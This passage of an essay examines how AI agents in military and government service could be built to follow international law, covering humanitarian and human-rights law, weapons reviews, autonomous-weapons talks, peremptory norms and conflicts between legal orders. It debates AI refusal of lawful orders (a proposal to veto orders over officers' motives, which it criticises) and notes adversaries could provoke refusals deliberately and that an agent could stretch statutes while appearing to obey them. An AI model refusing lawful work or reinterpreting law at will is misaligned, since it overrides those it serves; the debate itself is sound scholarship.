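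If an AI agent followed the 1996 opinion, it would treat a killing that complies with humanitarian law as compatible with the right to life. That would probably allow the strike on the commander.

The Court's later cases are less clear. In its 2004 opinion on the wall that Israel was building in occupied Palestinian territory, it said that some rights fall only under humanitarian law, some only under human-rights law, and some under both. It still called humanitarian law the *lex specialis*. In *Democratic Republic of the Congo v. Uganda* (2005), it repeated the three categories but left out that phrase, and it found that Uganda had breached both bodies of law. It applied both again in its 2024 opinion on Israel's occupation. The Court has never explained how to sort a particular act into a category, which is what an engineer would most want to know.

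The European Court of Human Rights faced a direct conflict between human-rights law and humanitarian law in *Hassan v. United Kingdom* (2014). British troops had detained an Iraqi man during the 2003 invasion. The European Convention on Human Rights lists the permitted grounds for detention, and holding prisoners of war is not among them. The court read the Convention to allow detention under the Geneva Conventions, provided it was not arbitrary. Under this approach, both bodies of law apply, and judges interpret general human-rights law in light of the more specific humanitarian law.

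It makes sense to choose which law governs an AI agent by the kind of act. Humanitarian law has detailed rules about attacks on a battlefield, so it should usually govern them. It has much less detail on surveillance or policing, so human-rights law should carry more weight there. The case of the sleeping commander is hard because the army wants to use a battlefield method in a place where the police could do the job. Some lawyers would apply the stricter rule wherever the state has that much control. The 1996 opinion does not settle the point, so the designers would have to make a choice that could determine whether the commander lives.

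### Do human-rights treaties bind a state abroad?

If the house is in another country, lawyers may also dispute whether the attacking state owes the man any duties under human-rights treaties. (This is less of a problem under humanitarian law, which binds the parties to a conflict when they fight abroad.) In the Covenant, each state promises to respect the rights of everyone "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction". The United States has long held that a person must meet both conditions, and that the Covenant therefore does not apply to what American officials do abroad. The Human Rights Committee thinks either condition is enough. In its 2004 opinion, the International Court of Justice also concluded that the Covenant covers what a state does when it exercises jurisdiction outside its territory.

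The Committee went further in 2018, saying that a state must respect the right to life of people abroad whose lives its military activities affect in a direct and reasonably foreseeable way. That would include anyone under one of the state's drones. The Committee's interpretations carry weight but do not formally bind states.

The European Court of Human Rights has moved back and forth on whether people harmed by a state's military operations abroad are within that state's jurisdiction. In 2001 it rejected a case over NATO's bombing of a television station in Belgrade, holding that the victims were not within the bombing states' jurisdiction. In 2011 it held that Iraqis killed by British soldiers during security operations in Basra were within Britain's jurisdiction, because Britain had taken over some of the powers of a government there. In 2021 it found that Russia had no jurisdiction over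 people caught up in the five days of active fighting in its 2008 war with Georgia. In July 2025 it held that Russia's planned attacks across Ukraine brought their victims within Russia's jurisdiction.

An instruction to "follow the European Convention" would thus have meant different things to a military agent in 2021 and in 2025. Designers could avoid the problem by telling the agent to apply the right to life to everyone, everywhere. The designated law can go beyond what binds the state, even if some governments object that they never accepted such a duty. If humanitarian law determines which killings in combat are arbitrary, the broader rule would change little in combat and would mainly add protection against other killings, such as a strike on a suspected smuggler's boat.

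### How weapons are used and how they are built

Law-following AI is a proposal about how to design AI systems, so it fits awkwardly with humanitarian law, which focuses on how states use weapons. According to the workshop report, the International Court of Justice made the legality of even nuclear weapons depend mainly on the circumstances of their use.

Humanitarian law bans some weapons outright, including biological weapons and those that cause unnecessary suffering to soldiers, such as poisoned weapons. It also requires a check before a weapon goes into service. Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States is not a party to the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policy.

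Article 36 reviews are the most obvious place in existing law to test whether a military AI would obey the law, but they are limited. Each state reviews its own weapons and does not have to publish the result. The review also does not require that a weapon be able to refuse an order. A rifle passes even though it will fire at anyone it is aimed at. Reviewers may decide that an agent that sorts intelligence reports is not a weapon. Developers can also retrain a model after its review, so a state would need to repeat the review whenever the model's behaviour might have changed.

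O'Keefe and colleagues argue that design rules fit humanitarian law best where rules on use cannot ensure compliance. They think AI may be such a case, because models are opaque, develop unexpected behaviour, make systematic errors and are vulnerable to enemy interference. A commander cannot correct for errors that go unnoticed. A state that accepts this argument could make refusal tests part of its Article 36 review without waiting for a new treaty.

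### Should an AI refuse more readily than a soldier?

In October 1956, Israeli border police shot dead nearly fifty Arab villagers, many of whom were coming home from work unaware of a new curfew. The police had orders to shoot anyone who broke it. An Israeli court convicted eight of the officers, and Judge Benjamin Halevy wrote that a warning flies like a black flag over a manifestly unlawful order. International law similarly requires soldiers to refuse obviously illegal orders, and a soldier who obeys one cannot escape punishment by blaming his superior.

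The threshold is high partly out of fairness to soldiers. A private under fire has little information, no lawyer and perhaps two seconds to decide, and he may face a court martial if he wrongly disobeys. The threshold is also high because armies need people to act together. It differs between states. According to Grimal and Pollard, an American soldier may disobey only a clearly unlawful order, while a German soldier's orders must also respect human dignity and serve a military purpose.

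The private's threshold is meant to be fair to him, which is no reason to apply it to an AI. Nobody will imprison an AI for misjudging an order, and it can check the treaty, the rules of engagement and a map of protected sites in less time than the private takes to read the order. Grimal and Pollard propose a system in which separate components each make one determination about an order. They want it to reject unlawful orders, and also orders that comply with humanitarian law but show evident human error, including those that stem from human "flaws" such as revenge or self-preservation.

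This goes too far. An attack on an enemy tank is lawful even if the officer who ordered it hates the crew. An AI that vetoed the attack would have to guess at her motives, and it would be enforcing its designers' view of how officers should feel. It could reasonably ask her to confirm the coordinates. Grimal and Pollard compare their system to an aircraft's anti-stall mechanism, which corrects a pilot's mistake. They acknowledge that such mechanisms can fail. Anti-stall software on the Boeing 737 Max acted on false sensor readings and contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people.

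The case for a lower threshold is stronger when the order is probably unlawful but not obviously so. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, run by the charity Médecins Sans Frontières (Doctors Without Borders), and killed 42 people. The crew had mistaken it for a nearby building that the Taliban held. The hospital was on the military's no-strike list, but the crew did not have the list on board, and their headquarters did not notice that the coordinates matched. The order did not look manifestly unlawful to the crew. An AI agent that compared the coordinates with the list and held fire would probably have saved those people.

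O'Keefe and colleagues warn that the opposite mistake, wrongly refusing to engage a lawful target, could endanger the allied troops who rely on the weapon. If the same model runs in every unit, it may make the same mistake everywhere at once. An enemy who learned what triggers a refusal could also cause one deliberately, for instance by painting red crosses on ammunition trucks.

The two mistakes have different legal consequences. Humanitarian law permits attacks on lawful targets but almost never requires them, so a wrongful refusal to attack may lose a battle without breaking that law. Under human-rights law, inaction is more likely to be unlawful, because states must take reasonable steps to protect people from a known and immediate threat to their lives. A police AI that refused to let officers shoot a gunman in a school could put the state in breach.

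How readily an agent should refuse therefore depends largely on how much harm a delay would do. When officers have planned a strike for days, a serious doubt should be enough for the agent to hold back and ask a human who can check. When a patrol is under fire, a ten-minute pause may amount to a refusal. The presumption that someone whose status is in doubt is a civilian still applies, but the law requires only feasible checks, and fewer are feasible under fire.

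### What have states accepted?

States have agreed much more readily that the law applies to military AI than they have on how to make the AI comply. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than fifty states have endorsed it. The declaration is not legally binding, but it says that states must use AI in armed conflict in line with their obligations under humanitarian law. It also calls for legal reviews and for safeguards such as the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. O'Keefe and colleagues describe its principles as similar to law-following AI, but a state could honour the declaration by having a careful commander use a weapon that simply obeys orders.

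The UN General Assembly's resolution 79/239 of December 2024 covers military AI in general, including systems that are not weapons. According to the Lieber Institute, it recognises that international law applies at every stage, from research and development to review after use. Designers would build a refusal into a system during research and development, but the resolution does not call for this, and General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states.

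A third effort concerns only lethal autonomous weapons. States have discussed them for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts particular weapons and whose members decide by consensus. A draft from May 2025 would have banned autonomous weapons if their operators could not anticipate or control the effects well enough to comply with humanitarian law. According to the Lieber Institute, the draft also made clear that humanitarian law places obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, but not on machines. This conflicts with the idea of giving AI agents legal duties, but not with building them to refuse unlawful orders.

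In early September 2026 the expert group adopted a report with possible elements of an agreement. EJIL:Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) calls this a significant diplomatic breakthrough but finds problems in the report's definition. The definition covers any combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. Because it depends on what the combination can do, a sensor or a piece of analytical software might count as part of a weapon, and might then need an Article 36 review. It is unclear whether states intended this.

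*US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026) relays a report, based on anonymous sources, that American and Russian diplomats removed a requirement for "predictable and reliable" operation from the text in the last 15 hours of talks. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) still judged the text a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

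Those negotiations did not start. Before the Convention's review conference in November, Türk called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on systems that humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control, Edwards (2026) reports in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Farge (2026), in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*. By 3:30 on the last morning, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" in the proposal, and a reference to prohibitions and restrictions had disappeared, according to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. States agreed to elaborate an instrument by 2028 and left open whether it would be binding.

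Even a binding instrument might leave out much of what governments will ask AI agents to do in war. An agent that decides which prisoners to release, or drafts the legal memo approving a strike, might not be covered because it does not identify, select and engage a target.

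## Could peremptory norms be a minimum for every state's AI?

Any treaty on autonomous weapons will bind only the states that join it. Peremptory norms, such as the bans on genocide and slavery, already bind every state, whether or not it agreed to them. If every government's AI agents refused to breach these norms, people everywhere would have at least some protection, including from their own state.

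### How a norm becomes peremptory

Article 53 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a peremptory norm as a norm of general international law that "the international community of States as a whole" accepts as permitting no derogation, which means that states cannot make special arrangements that depart from it. Two states can agree to set aside most customary rules between themselves, but not the ban on trading slaves. Only a later norm of the same rank can change a peremptory norm.

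States therefore have to accept a peremptory norm twice, first as general law, usually custom, and then as law that no state may opt out of, as de Wet (2019) explains in *Entrenching international values through positive law*. A "very large and representative majority" of states is enough, according to the International Law Commission's *Peremptory norms of general international law (jus cogens)* (2022). Persistent objection can exempt a state from ordinary custom, but not from a peremptory norm. South Africa's apartheid government tried it with the ban on racial discrimination, and other states rejected its claim.

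New peremptory norms can emerge, and under Article 64 they void any existing treaty that conflicts with them. Designers would therefore have to keep an AI's list of norms up to date.

The Convention does not name any peremptory norms. The closest thing to an official list is an annex to the 23 conclusions that the Commission, a UN body of legal experts, adopted in 2022. It contains eight norms:

- the prohibition of aggression
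- the prohibition of genocide
- the prohibition of crimes against humanity
- the basic rules of international humanitarian law
- the prohibition of racial discrimination and apartheid
- the prohibition of slavery
- the prohibition of torture
- the right of self-determination

The Commission says the list is not exhaustive. It collected norms it had called peremptory in earlier work, without testing them against the criteria in its own conclusions. It also did not define the norms, so an engineer who gave an AI these eight headings would have to find the rules elsewhere.

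### Why these norms might suit every government's AI

The main attraction of peremptory norms is that they bind every state, even one that never accepted them. The ban on torture, for example, binds states that have not joined the Convention against Torture. A company that sells the same model to forty governments could therefore build in this minimum without checking which treaties each has ratified.

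The norms also leave little room for excuses. A state can sometimes justify breaking an ordinary international obligation, for instance because it faced a grave danger or because another state broke the rules first. According to the International Law Commission, no such justification applies to a breach of a peremptory norm. This would make an AI agent harder to persuade to break them. An official who wants it to help torture a suspect will probably claim there is an emergency, and the agent could refuse without deciding whether the claim is true.

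Rival governments might also accept the same limits. China and the United States disagree about press freedom and privacy, but neither claims a right to commit genocide or keep slaves. A government that built these bans into its AI would give up nothing it has a right to do. However, rivals could not easily inspect each other's military models, and a government planning a war of aggression would have a strong reason to cheat. The minimum would therefore work better as a public commitment that each state could make alone than as a bargain that depends on the other side keeping its word.

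### What happens to a treaty or statute that conflicts with a peremptory norm?

Suppose two governments secretly agree to torture each other's exiled dissidents on request. Under Article 53 the whole treaty is void from the start, even if its other articles deal with customs duties, and neither government owes the other anything under it. If a treaty was lawful when states made it but conflicts with a peremptory norm that emerged later, the parts that don't conflict with the norm can sometimes remain in force.

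Customs, unilateral promises and binding decisions of international organisations also have no force if they conflict with a peremptory norm. Tladi (2024) notes in *The UN ILC's Draft Conclusions on the Peremptory Norms* that the Commission's commentary applies this even to decisions of the UN Security Council, a position that several states disliked.

The Commission does not want states to declare treaties void on their own authority. It recommends that a state that considers a treaty void notify the other states concerned and normally wait at least three months for objections. If another state objects and offers to take the dispute to a court whose ruling would bind them both, the first state should wait for the outcome. An AI agent could respect this procedure by refusing to take part in the torture and leaving the status of the treaty to government lawyers.

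None of the Commission's conclusions voids a national statute. In *Prosecutor v Furundzija* (1998), the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia considered statutes that authorise torture. Anto Furundžija, a Bosnian Croat commander, had interrogated a woman while another soldier raped and threatened her, and the tribunal sentenced him to ten years in prison. It said that the ban on torture removes the international legitimacy of any law, administrative act or court decision that authorises torture. The judges reasoned that it would be senseless to void a treaty that provided for torture but ignore a statute that did the same. Other states need not recognise such a statute, and a torturer who relied on it could still be prosecuted abroad, or at home under a later government.

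This passage was an aside, because Furundžija did not claim that a statute had authorised his acts. Nor does it establish that such a statute would be invalid in domestic law, which depends on the state's own constitution. On the orthodox view, British courts would have to apply an Act of Parliament that clearly authorised torture. Switzerland, by contrast, must declare a popular initiative invalid if it would violate peremptory norms. In 1996 its parliament invalidated an initiative under which some asylum seekers would have been deported without any check on whether they would face persecution.

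An AI agent that followed only domestic law might therefore obey a statute authorising torture in one country and disregard the same statute in another. An agent also bound by peremptory norms would refuse to obey it in either country. This minimum makes the most difference in countries where the legislature has authorised an atrocity or the courts cannot stop one.

Peremptory norms do much less for victims who want compensation. In 1944 German forces deported an Italian, Luigi Ferrini, to forced labour in Germany. Sixty years later Italy's highest court let him sue the German state, and Germany took Italy to the International Court of Justice. Italy argued that the norms Germany had broken outranked Germany's immunity from suit. In *Jurisdictional Immunities of the State* (2012), the Court ruled for Germany by twelve votes to three. It saw no conflict between the two sets of rules, because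 peremptory norms determine whether a state's conduct was lawful, while immunity determines whether another state's courts may hear the case. Italy's Constitutional Court later refused to give the ruling full effect.

The European Court of Human Rights had reached a similar result in 2001, ruling by nine votes to eight that Britain could bar a man who said he had been tortured in Kuwait from suing Kuwait in British courts. Lusted (2020), in *Treaties, Peremptory Norms and International Courts*, takes such cases as evidence that courts do not really treat peremptory norms as superior law. She quotes the jurist Antonio Cassese, who observed that the doctrine had never voided a treaty. De Wet agrees that courts mostly invoke these norms to add moral weight to results they could have reached without them.

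This is a good reason to expect little from peremptory norms in court, but a weaker objection to putting them in an AI. Neither court held that a government may use torture or forced labour. An AI agent has to decide whether to carry out an act, and the 2012 judgment did not make such acts lawful.

### The dispute over the list

Tladi led the Commission's work on peremptory norms and is now a judge at the International Court of Justice. He describes what happened when the list reached the UN General Assembly in 2022. Diplomats negotiated a resolution that would merely take note of the conclusions, and Australia proposed leaving the list out of its wording. The text would have passed if nobody had objected by a deadline. China, Russia, Morocco and Cameroon objected. (South Africa and Sierra Leone, which supported the Commission's work, then objected too, for tactical reasons.)

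According to Tladi, all the opponents except Russia objected to the list, and the right of self-determination was the most contentious item. He adds that all four opponents had been accused of breaching norms on the list. Morocco, for example, controls most of Western Sahara, whose people were promised a vote on independence that has never been held. Tladi is defending his own project, and the talks took place behind closed doors, but his count matters because the legal test is whether a very large majority of states accepts a norm, and four states out of 193 cannot prevent that.

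The next year's resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Peremptory norms of general international law (jus cogens)* (2023), passed without a vote. It takes note of the conclusions, the list and governments' comments on them, but doesn't endorse the conclusions or the list. The United Kingdom Mission to the United Nations' *Explanation of Position* (2023) says that the conclusions "do not in all respects reflect current law or practice". According to Tladi, even the United States and Israel, among the sharpest critics, accepted the basic test for identifying a peremptory norm. Governments disagree much more about self-determination and the status of the list than about whether the prohibition of genocide belongs on it.

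De Wet reports the criticism that judges and professors can turn their own preferences into higher law, and that powerful states could use such a hierarchy to impose their values on others. Most of the norms that authors cite have roots in Western liberal thought. Costelloe (2011), in *Political Constructivism and Reasoning About Peremptory Norms of International Law*, asks how societies with such different values could agree on fundamental principles. He suggests asking which principles people would choose impartially, without knowing which society they belonged to.

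The history of peremptory norms partly rebuts the charge that the West imposed them. At the 1969 conference, socialist and newly independent states supported Article 53, while France was reluctant. The struggle against colonial rule also did much to establish the norms against apartheid and for self-determination. But states can agree on a heading such as "torture" while disagreeing about what it covers, and de Wet thinks the norms are either very narrow or very vague for this reason. Building the norms into an AI would expose the disagreement, because its designers would have to choose a definition.

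Designers could leave self-determination out of the minimum, arguing that an AI has no good way to decide which peoples may claim a state. Some governments would then accept the minimum more easily, but the omission would also reward governments that objected because they are accused of violating the norm.

### What the minimum would allow

An agent that checked only these eight norms could still commit most of the abuses that citizens of a functioning democracy have reason to fear. It could buy a year of location data for a whole city, send out the unlawful Robodebt notices, forge a vote count or steer contracts to the minister's brother. Stealing an election might violate self-determination on a broad reading, but the Commission's list does not specify this.

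Military AI agents bound only by peremptory norms might still obey a president who orders them to kill an election rival. A single murder is not genocide, and it is a crime against humanity only as part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. In peacetime, humanitarian law would not prohibit the killing either. The Geneva Observer's *The UN International Law Commission fiddles as the Earth burns* criticises the Commission for leaving the basic principles of human-rights law, including the right to life, off its list of peremptory norms. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights has treated the right to life as peremptory, and designers who took the same view could close this gap.

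It is also unclear whether peremptory norms forbid the deportation flight to a country where a man would face torture. The list includes the ban on torture but does not mention sending people where they would face it. Switzerland treated a ban on returning people to persecution as peremptory in 1996, but De Wet notes that courts have not generally extended peremptory status from a prohibition to the duties that support it.

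The ban on racial discrimination reaches further into everyday administration. From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a risk-scoring system for childcare benefits that counted a lack of Dutch nationality against applicants. An AI agent bound by the peremptory minimum should at least have raised the alarm. But the International Court of Justice held in 2021 that the main treaty against racial discrimination does not cover distinctions based on current nationality as such, so the agent would have needed to investigate whether the system was really singling out ethnic groups.

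De Wet warns that raising a few norms above the rest may weaken respect for the others. If a state's AI checked only for atrocities, officials could start to treat its compliance as proof that an act is legal.

### What could an AI check before acting?

The Convention against Torture defines torture as the intentional infliction of severe physical or mental pain or suffering, for a purpose such as getting a confession, with an official's involvement. An AI agent asked to plan an interrogation could easily refuse to schedule electric shocks. It could also compare the proposed methods with past rulings, add up the hours without sleep and read the prisoner's medical file.

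The word "severe" in the definition of torture is harder to apply. In 1978 the European Court of Human Rights considered five techniques that Britain had used on prisoners in Northern Ireland, including hooding, constant noise and sleep deprivation. It called them inhuman and degrading but not torture, and the International Law Commission's list of peremptory norms names only torture. In 2002, US Justice Department lawyers wrote that physical pain counted as torture only if it matched the pain of organ failure or death. The department withdrew the memo two years later. An agent that took its definition from its own government's lawyers would have changed its behaviour twice, while the peremptory norm stayed the same. Designers could avoid this by having the agent refuse all cruel or inhuman treatment, which human-rights law already bans.

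The agent also has only the information people give it. If it translates questions for a friendly intelligence service, it may have no information about what that service does to the prisoner who answers them.

**Aggression.** The UN Charter bans the use of force between states, except in self-defence against an armed attack or when the Security Council authorises it. An agent asked to plan air strikes could find out whether the targets are in another country, whether that country's government has consented and whether the Council has passed a resolution. If the orders were to annex a neighbour that had attacked nobody, the agent could refuse with some confidence.

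Many cases are less clear. In 1966 the Commission referred to a peremptory ban on the use of force, but later to a ban on "aggression", which may leave out minor border raids. De Wet adds that states have disputed the limits of self-defence for decades, and that a looser reading of self-defence narrows the ban. On 7 March 2003 Britain's attorney general advised that a reasonable case could be made for invading Iraq without a new Security Council resolution, but that getting one would be the safest course. Ten days later he publicly stated that the invasion would be lawful. An AI agent could have predicted other lawyers' objections but not settled the question for them.

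The agent would also depend on its government for the facts. On 31 August 1939, SS men posing as Poles seized a German radio station at Gleiwitz to make Poland look like the attacker. An agent that received only German military reports might have concluded that Germany was defending itself. An agent could also wrongly see aggression and refuse to defend a country under attack, which would be just as serious. For this norm, the agent should probably refuse on its own only in flagrant cases and otherwise send its doubts to people with independent access to the evidence.

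**Genocide.** The Genocide Convention of 1948 covers killing and certain other acts, such as preventing births, when the perpetrator intends to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, in whole or in part. An AI agent could notice that officials had chosen people for arrest or sterilisation by ethnicity. If it had access to orders from different offices, it could also compare them and find a pattern that no single clerk would see.

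An AI agent could seldom be sure of the intent behind a request. In 2007, fourteen years after Bosnia brought its case, the International Court of Justice held that Bosnian Serb forces had committed genocide at Srebrenica, where they killed more than 7,000 men and boys in July 1995. The Court also found that mass killings had taken place elsewhere in Bosnia, but it was not convinced that those killers meant to destroy Bosnian Muslims as a group. At Srebrenica, officers gathered buses to remove the women and children. An AI agent told to find those buses could have asked whether the passengers wanted to leave, but nothing in the request would have revealed the plan to kill the men.

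An agent asked to help with the killing itself could refuse at once and leave a court to decide whether it was genocide, because shooting prisoners breaks the basic rules of humanitarian law whatever the killers intend.

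## How do courts and treaties settle conflicts between legal orders?

Shooting prisoners is illegal under almost every body of law, so an AI agent can refuse to help without asking which body of law takes priority. A deportation flight is a harder case if a statute lets the interior minister order it but a treaty the state has ratified forbids it. If the flight went ahead, an international court would find that the state had broken the law, while a court in the minister's own country might find that the minister had acted legally. Both rulings could be correct, because each court applies the law of its own legal order.

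### Domestic law is no excuse

Under Article 27 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state cannot justify breaking a treaty by citing its own law, including its constitution. Otherwise any government could escape a treaty by passing a statute against it. The Convention makes one narrow exception, for a state that joined the treaty in obvious violation of a fundamental domestic rule about who may conclude treaties.

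Article 3 of the Articles on State Responsibility, which the International Law Commission finished in 2001, applies the same principle to every international obligation. International law alone determines whether a state's act is internationally wrongful, even if the act is lawful under the state's own law. The Articles are not a treaty, but international courts often rely on them. Under the Articles, a state is also responsible for what its courts, provinces and junior officials do.

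International law does not cancel the statute, however. In 2012, the International Court of Justice ruled that Italian judgments had breached Germany's immunity. The court did not strike down the judgments itself, but ordered Italy to deprive them of effect, by legislation or another method of its choosing. Similarly, the state breaches the treaty if the deportation flight leaves, but the treaty usually does not authorize a ministry clerk to ignore the statute. The main exception is international criminal law, which binds individuals directly, including the torturer who relies on a statute.

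### A ruling that bound the United States but not Texas

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) concerned José Medellín, a Mexican citizen whom a Texas court had sentenced to death for murder. The Texas authorities had never told him that he could ask the Mexican consulate for help, although a treaty on consular relations required them to. In 2004 the International Court of Justice held that 51 Mexicans in this position, including Medellín, were entitled to have their convictions and sentences reconsidered, even if they had raised the point too late under state rules. President George W. Bush then told state courts in a memorandum to comply, but the Texas courts refused.

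The Supreme Court sided with Texas by six votes to three. The majority accepted that the 2004 judgment created an international obligation for the United States. But it held that the judgment was not domestic law, because Congress had passed no statute to implement it and the treaties behind it did not take effect in American courts on their own. The majority read the UN Charter's statement that each member "undertakes to comply" with the International Court's decisions as a promise of future action by the government and Congress. It also held that the President could not make the judgment domestic law by himself. Texas executed Medellín that August, and the International Court later found that the United States had violated its order to prevent the execution.

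An AI agent that checked only American law would have found no obstacle to preparing the execution. But the ruling did not forbid clemency, and in 2004 Oklahoma's governor had commuted the death sentence of another of the 51 men, Osbaldo Torres. Domestic law often permits a breach of international law without requiring one. In such cases, an official or an AI agent advising her can look for a course that is lawful in both legal orders.

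### How constitutions rank international law

When no such course exists, domestic judges look to their own constitution for a ranking. Five constitutions give quite different ones.

| State | Treaty against statute | Custom against statute | International law against the constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | The later one prevails if the treaty is self-executing; otherwise the statute does | Statute prevails | Constitution prevails |
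| United Kingdom | Act of Parliament prevails | Act of Parliament prevails | No single written constitution; Parliament is sovereign |
| Germany | A later statute can override the treaty | Custom prevails (Article 25 of the Basic Law) | Constitution prevails |
| Netherlands | Treaty prevails if the provision binds everyone (Article 94) | Statute prevails | A treaty can depart from the constitution if two-thirds of the votes in each chamber support it |
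| Russia | Treaty prevails (Article 15) | Unsettled | Constitution prevails, even over rulings of international bodies (Article 79, as amended in 2020) |

The American row omits some complications. According to the Congressional Research Service's *International Law and Agreements*, scholars estimate that more than 90 per cent of the country's international agreements are executive agreements, which the president makes without the Senate consent that a treaty requires. Those that Congress has authorised have the same rank as statutes. Those that rest on the president's own powers yield to a conflicting statute if the matter is expressly within Congress's authority. An American AI agent told to "follow treaties" would therefore need to check how each agreement was made as well as what it requires.

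Germany treats treaties and custom differently. In a case the Federal Constitutional Court decided in December 2015, a treaty between Germany and Turkey exempted the wages a man had earned in Turkey from German tax. A later German statute allowed the exemption only if he proved that he had paid tax in Turkey or that Turkey had waived it. The court upheld the statute even though it departed from the treaty. A German tax agent would have had to charge the man, while a Dutch agent with a similar treaty and statute would probably have had to exempt him. If the exemption had come from custom, the German agent would have had to exempt him and the Dutch agent would have had to charge him.

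Dutch courts may not test an Act of Parliament against the constitution, so treaties provide much of the protection that constitutional rights provide elsewhere. In February 2020 a court in The Hague refused to apply the legislation behind SyRI, a system that combined government databases to identify people who might be committing benefits fraud. The judges held that the legislation violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. An AI agent running SyRI could therefore have found grounds to object within Dutch law, whereas a British agent running the same system under a clear Act of Parliament would have had to continue.

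Russia's 1993 constitution gives treaties priority over ordinary statutes, but since 2015 the Constitutional Court has had the power to block judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. In 2017 the Constitutional Court let the government withhold about €1.9 billion that the European Court had awarded to former shareholders of the oil company Yukos. Amendments in 2020 wrote this power into the constitution, so Russia will not carry out an international body's decision if the Constitutional Court finds that it rests on a reading of a treaty that contradicts the constitution.

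American courts also insist on final authority within their own country, though they are far more independent of the government. In *Sanchez-Llamas v. Oregon* (2006), the Supreme Court held that the consular treaty lets states enforce time limits on raising claims, although the International Court had said such limits must not block claims under the treaty. According to the Congressional Research Service, American judges also give "great weight" to the executive's view of what a treaty means. Designers who load a treaty's text into an AI agent would still have to tell it whose interpretation to follow.

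### Reading the conflict away

Judges can often avoid ranking domestic and international law by reading the domestic law to fit the state's international obligations. This is called consistent interpretation, and American lawyers name it after a schooner, the *Charming Betsy*. In 1800 a US Navy captain seized the ship under a statute that banned trade between Americans and France. Its owner, formerly an American, had become a subject of Denmark, which was neutral. In 1804 the Supreme Court held that the statute did not cover him. *The Charming Betsy Canon* (Jacobson and Finan, 2025) quotes the Court's rule that judges must not read an Act of Congress to violate the law of nations "if any other possible construction remains".

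A federal statute forbade American military bases overseas to discriminate against US citizens in hiring unless a "treaty" allowed it. The United States had promised the Philippines, in an executive agreement that never went to the Senate, that bases there would prefer Filipino workers. In *Weinberger v. Rossi* (1982), the Supreme Court read "treaty" to include such agreements, so the bases could obey the statute and keep the promise. An AI agent handling applications at one of those bases might have read "treaty" in its narrow constitutional sense and unnecessarily put the country in breach of the agreement.

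When courts interpret a statute to avoid a conflict with a treaty, they can depart far from its apparent meaning. In 1987 Congress made it illegal for the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) to maintain an office in the United States, whatever other provisions of law might allow. The attorney general concluded that he had to close the PLO's observer mission to the United Nations in New York, even though the United States had agreed with the UN to let such missions operate. A federal judge ruled in 1988 that the statute did not apply to the mission, because Congress had not clearly said that it intended to override that agreement. The government did not appeal.

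Jacobson and Finan want courts to use the canon more, and they show that judges apply it unevenly, especially in trade cases. In 2018, the first Trump administration restricted imports of Canadian solar products. A court upheld the restrictions, although Jacobson and Finan think a trade agreement plainly prohibited them. An international tribunal later interpreted the agreement as they do, and the court's decision was reversed. They expect the canon to matter more since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), in which the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of ambiguous statutes. Anyone who builds an AI for an agency therefore runs a risk in relying on the interpretation its managers find convenient, because a court may reject it.

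Consistent interpretation suits an AI agent well because it respects both legal orders and lets the legislature override it with explicit wording. But a language model can produce a "possible construction" of almost any sentence, so an agent that accepted every reading it could invent would be amending statutes while appearing to obey them.

The method fails when the statute is clear. In November 2023 the UK Supreme Court held that the government could not send asylum seekers to Rwanda, because there was a real risk that Rwanda would return them to countries where they faced persecution. The government then signed a new treaty with Rwanda and said this removed the risk. Parliament went on to pass the Safety of Rwanda (Asylum and Immigration) Act 2024. The Act required every decision-maker, from immigration officers to judges, to treat Rwanda as a safe country, and provided that international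 law did not affect its validity.

An AI agent processing claims under British law would have had to accept Parliament's answer that Rwanda was generally safe, whatever the evidence. No honest reading of the Act would have let it decide that question afresh, though it could have considered an applicant's particular circumstances. Parliament repealed the Act in 2025, before the government had removed anyone by force.

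### When two international obligations conflict

Choosing international law as the standard would still leave conflicts. De Wet describes it as a patchwork of treaties and customs that different groups of states adopted for different purposes, mostly with no formal ranking among them. Lawyers can resolve some conflicts by preferring the more specific rule, as the International Court did for killings in war. Under the Vienna Convention, the later of two treaties on the same subject prevails between states that joined both.

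These tools don't help much when a state has made incompatible promises to different partners. In the late 1980s the Netherlands held an American sergeant, Charles Short, who had killed his wife while stationed there. An agreement among NATO members required the Dutch to hand him over to the US military, which might have sought the death penalty. A protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights, which the United States had not joined, forbade the Dutch to expose him to that penalty. In 1990 the Dutch Supreme Court could not find a rule that made one treaty superior, so it weighed what was at stake under each obligation and decided that the government should not surrender him.

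The UN Charter is an exception because, under Article 103, a member's obligations under the Charter prevail over its obligations under any other international agreement. Members must also carry out the Security Council's binding decisions, so obligations under those decisions also prevail over other agreements. The other treaty remains in force but does not apply where it conflicts with the Charter. Article 103 mentions only agreements, and lawyers dispute whether it also covers customary international law.

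Courts have applied even this rule differently. British troops held Hilal al-Jedda in Basra for more than three years without charging him. The Security Council had authorised the forces in Iraq to intern people for security reasons, but the European Convention forbade this kind of detention. In 2007 Britain's highest court held that the Council's resolution prevailed under Article 103, but that the detention must infringe his rights no more than necessary. In 2011 the European Court of Human Rights found no conflict between the two. It presumed that the Council does not intend to make states violate human rights unless it clearly says so, and held that Britain had violated al-Jedda's right to liberty. An AI agent applying Article 103 would still have had to choose between these readings.

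### *Kadi*: the EU's court and the Security Council

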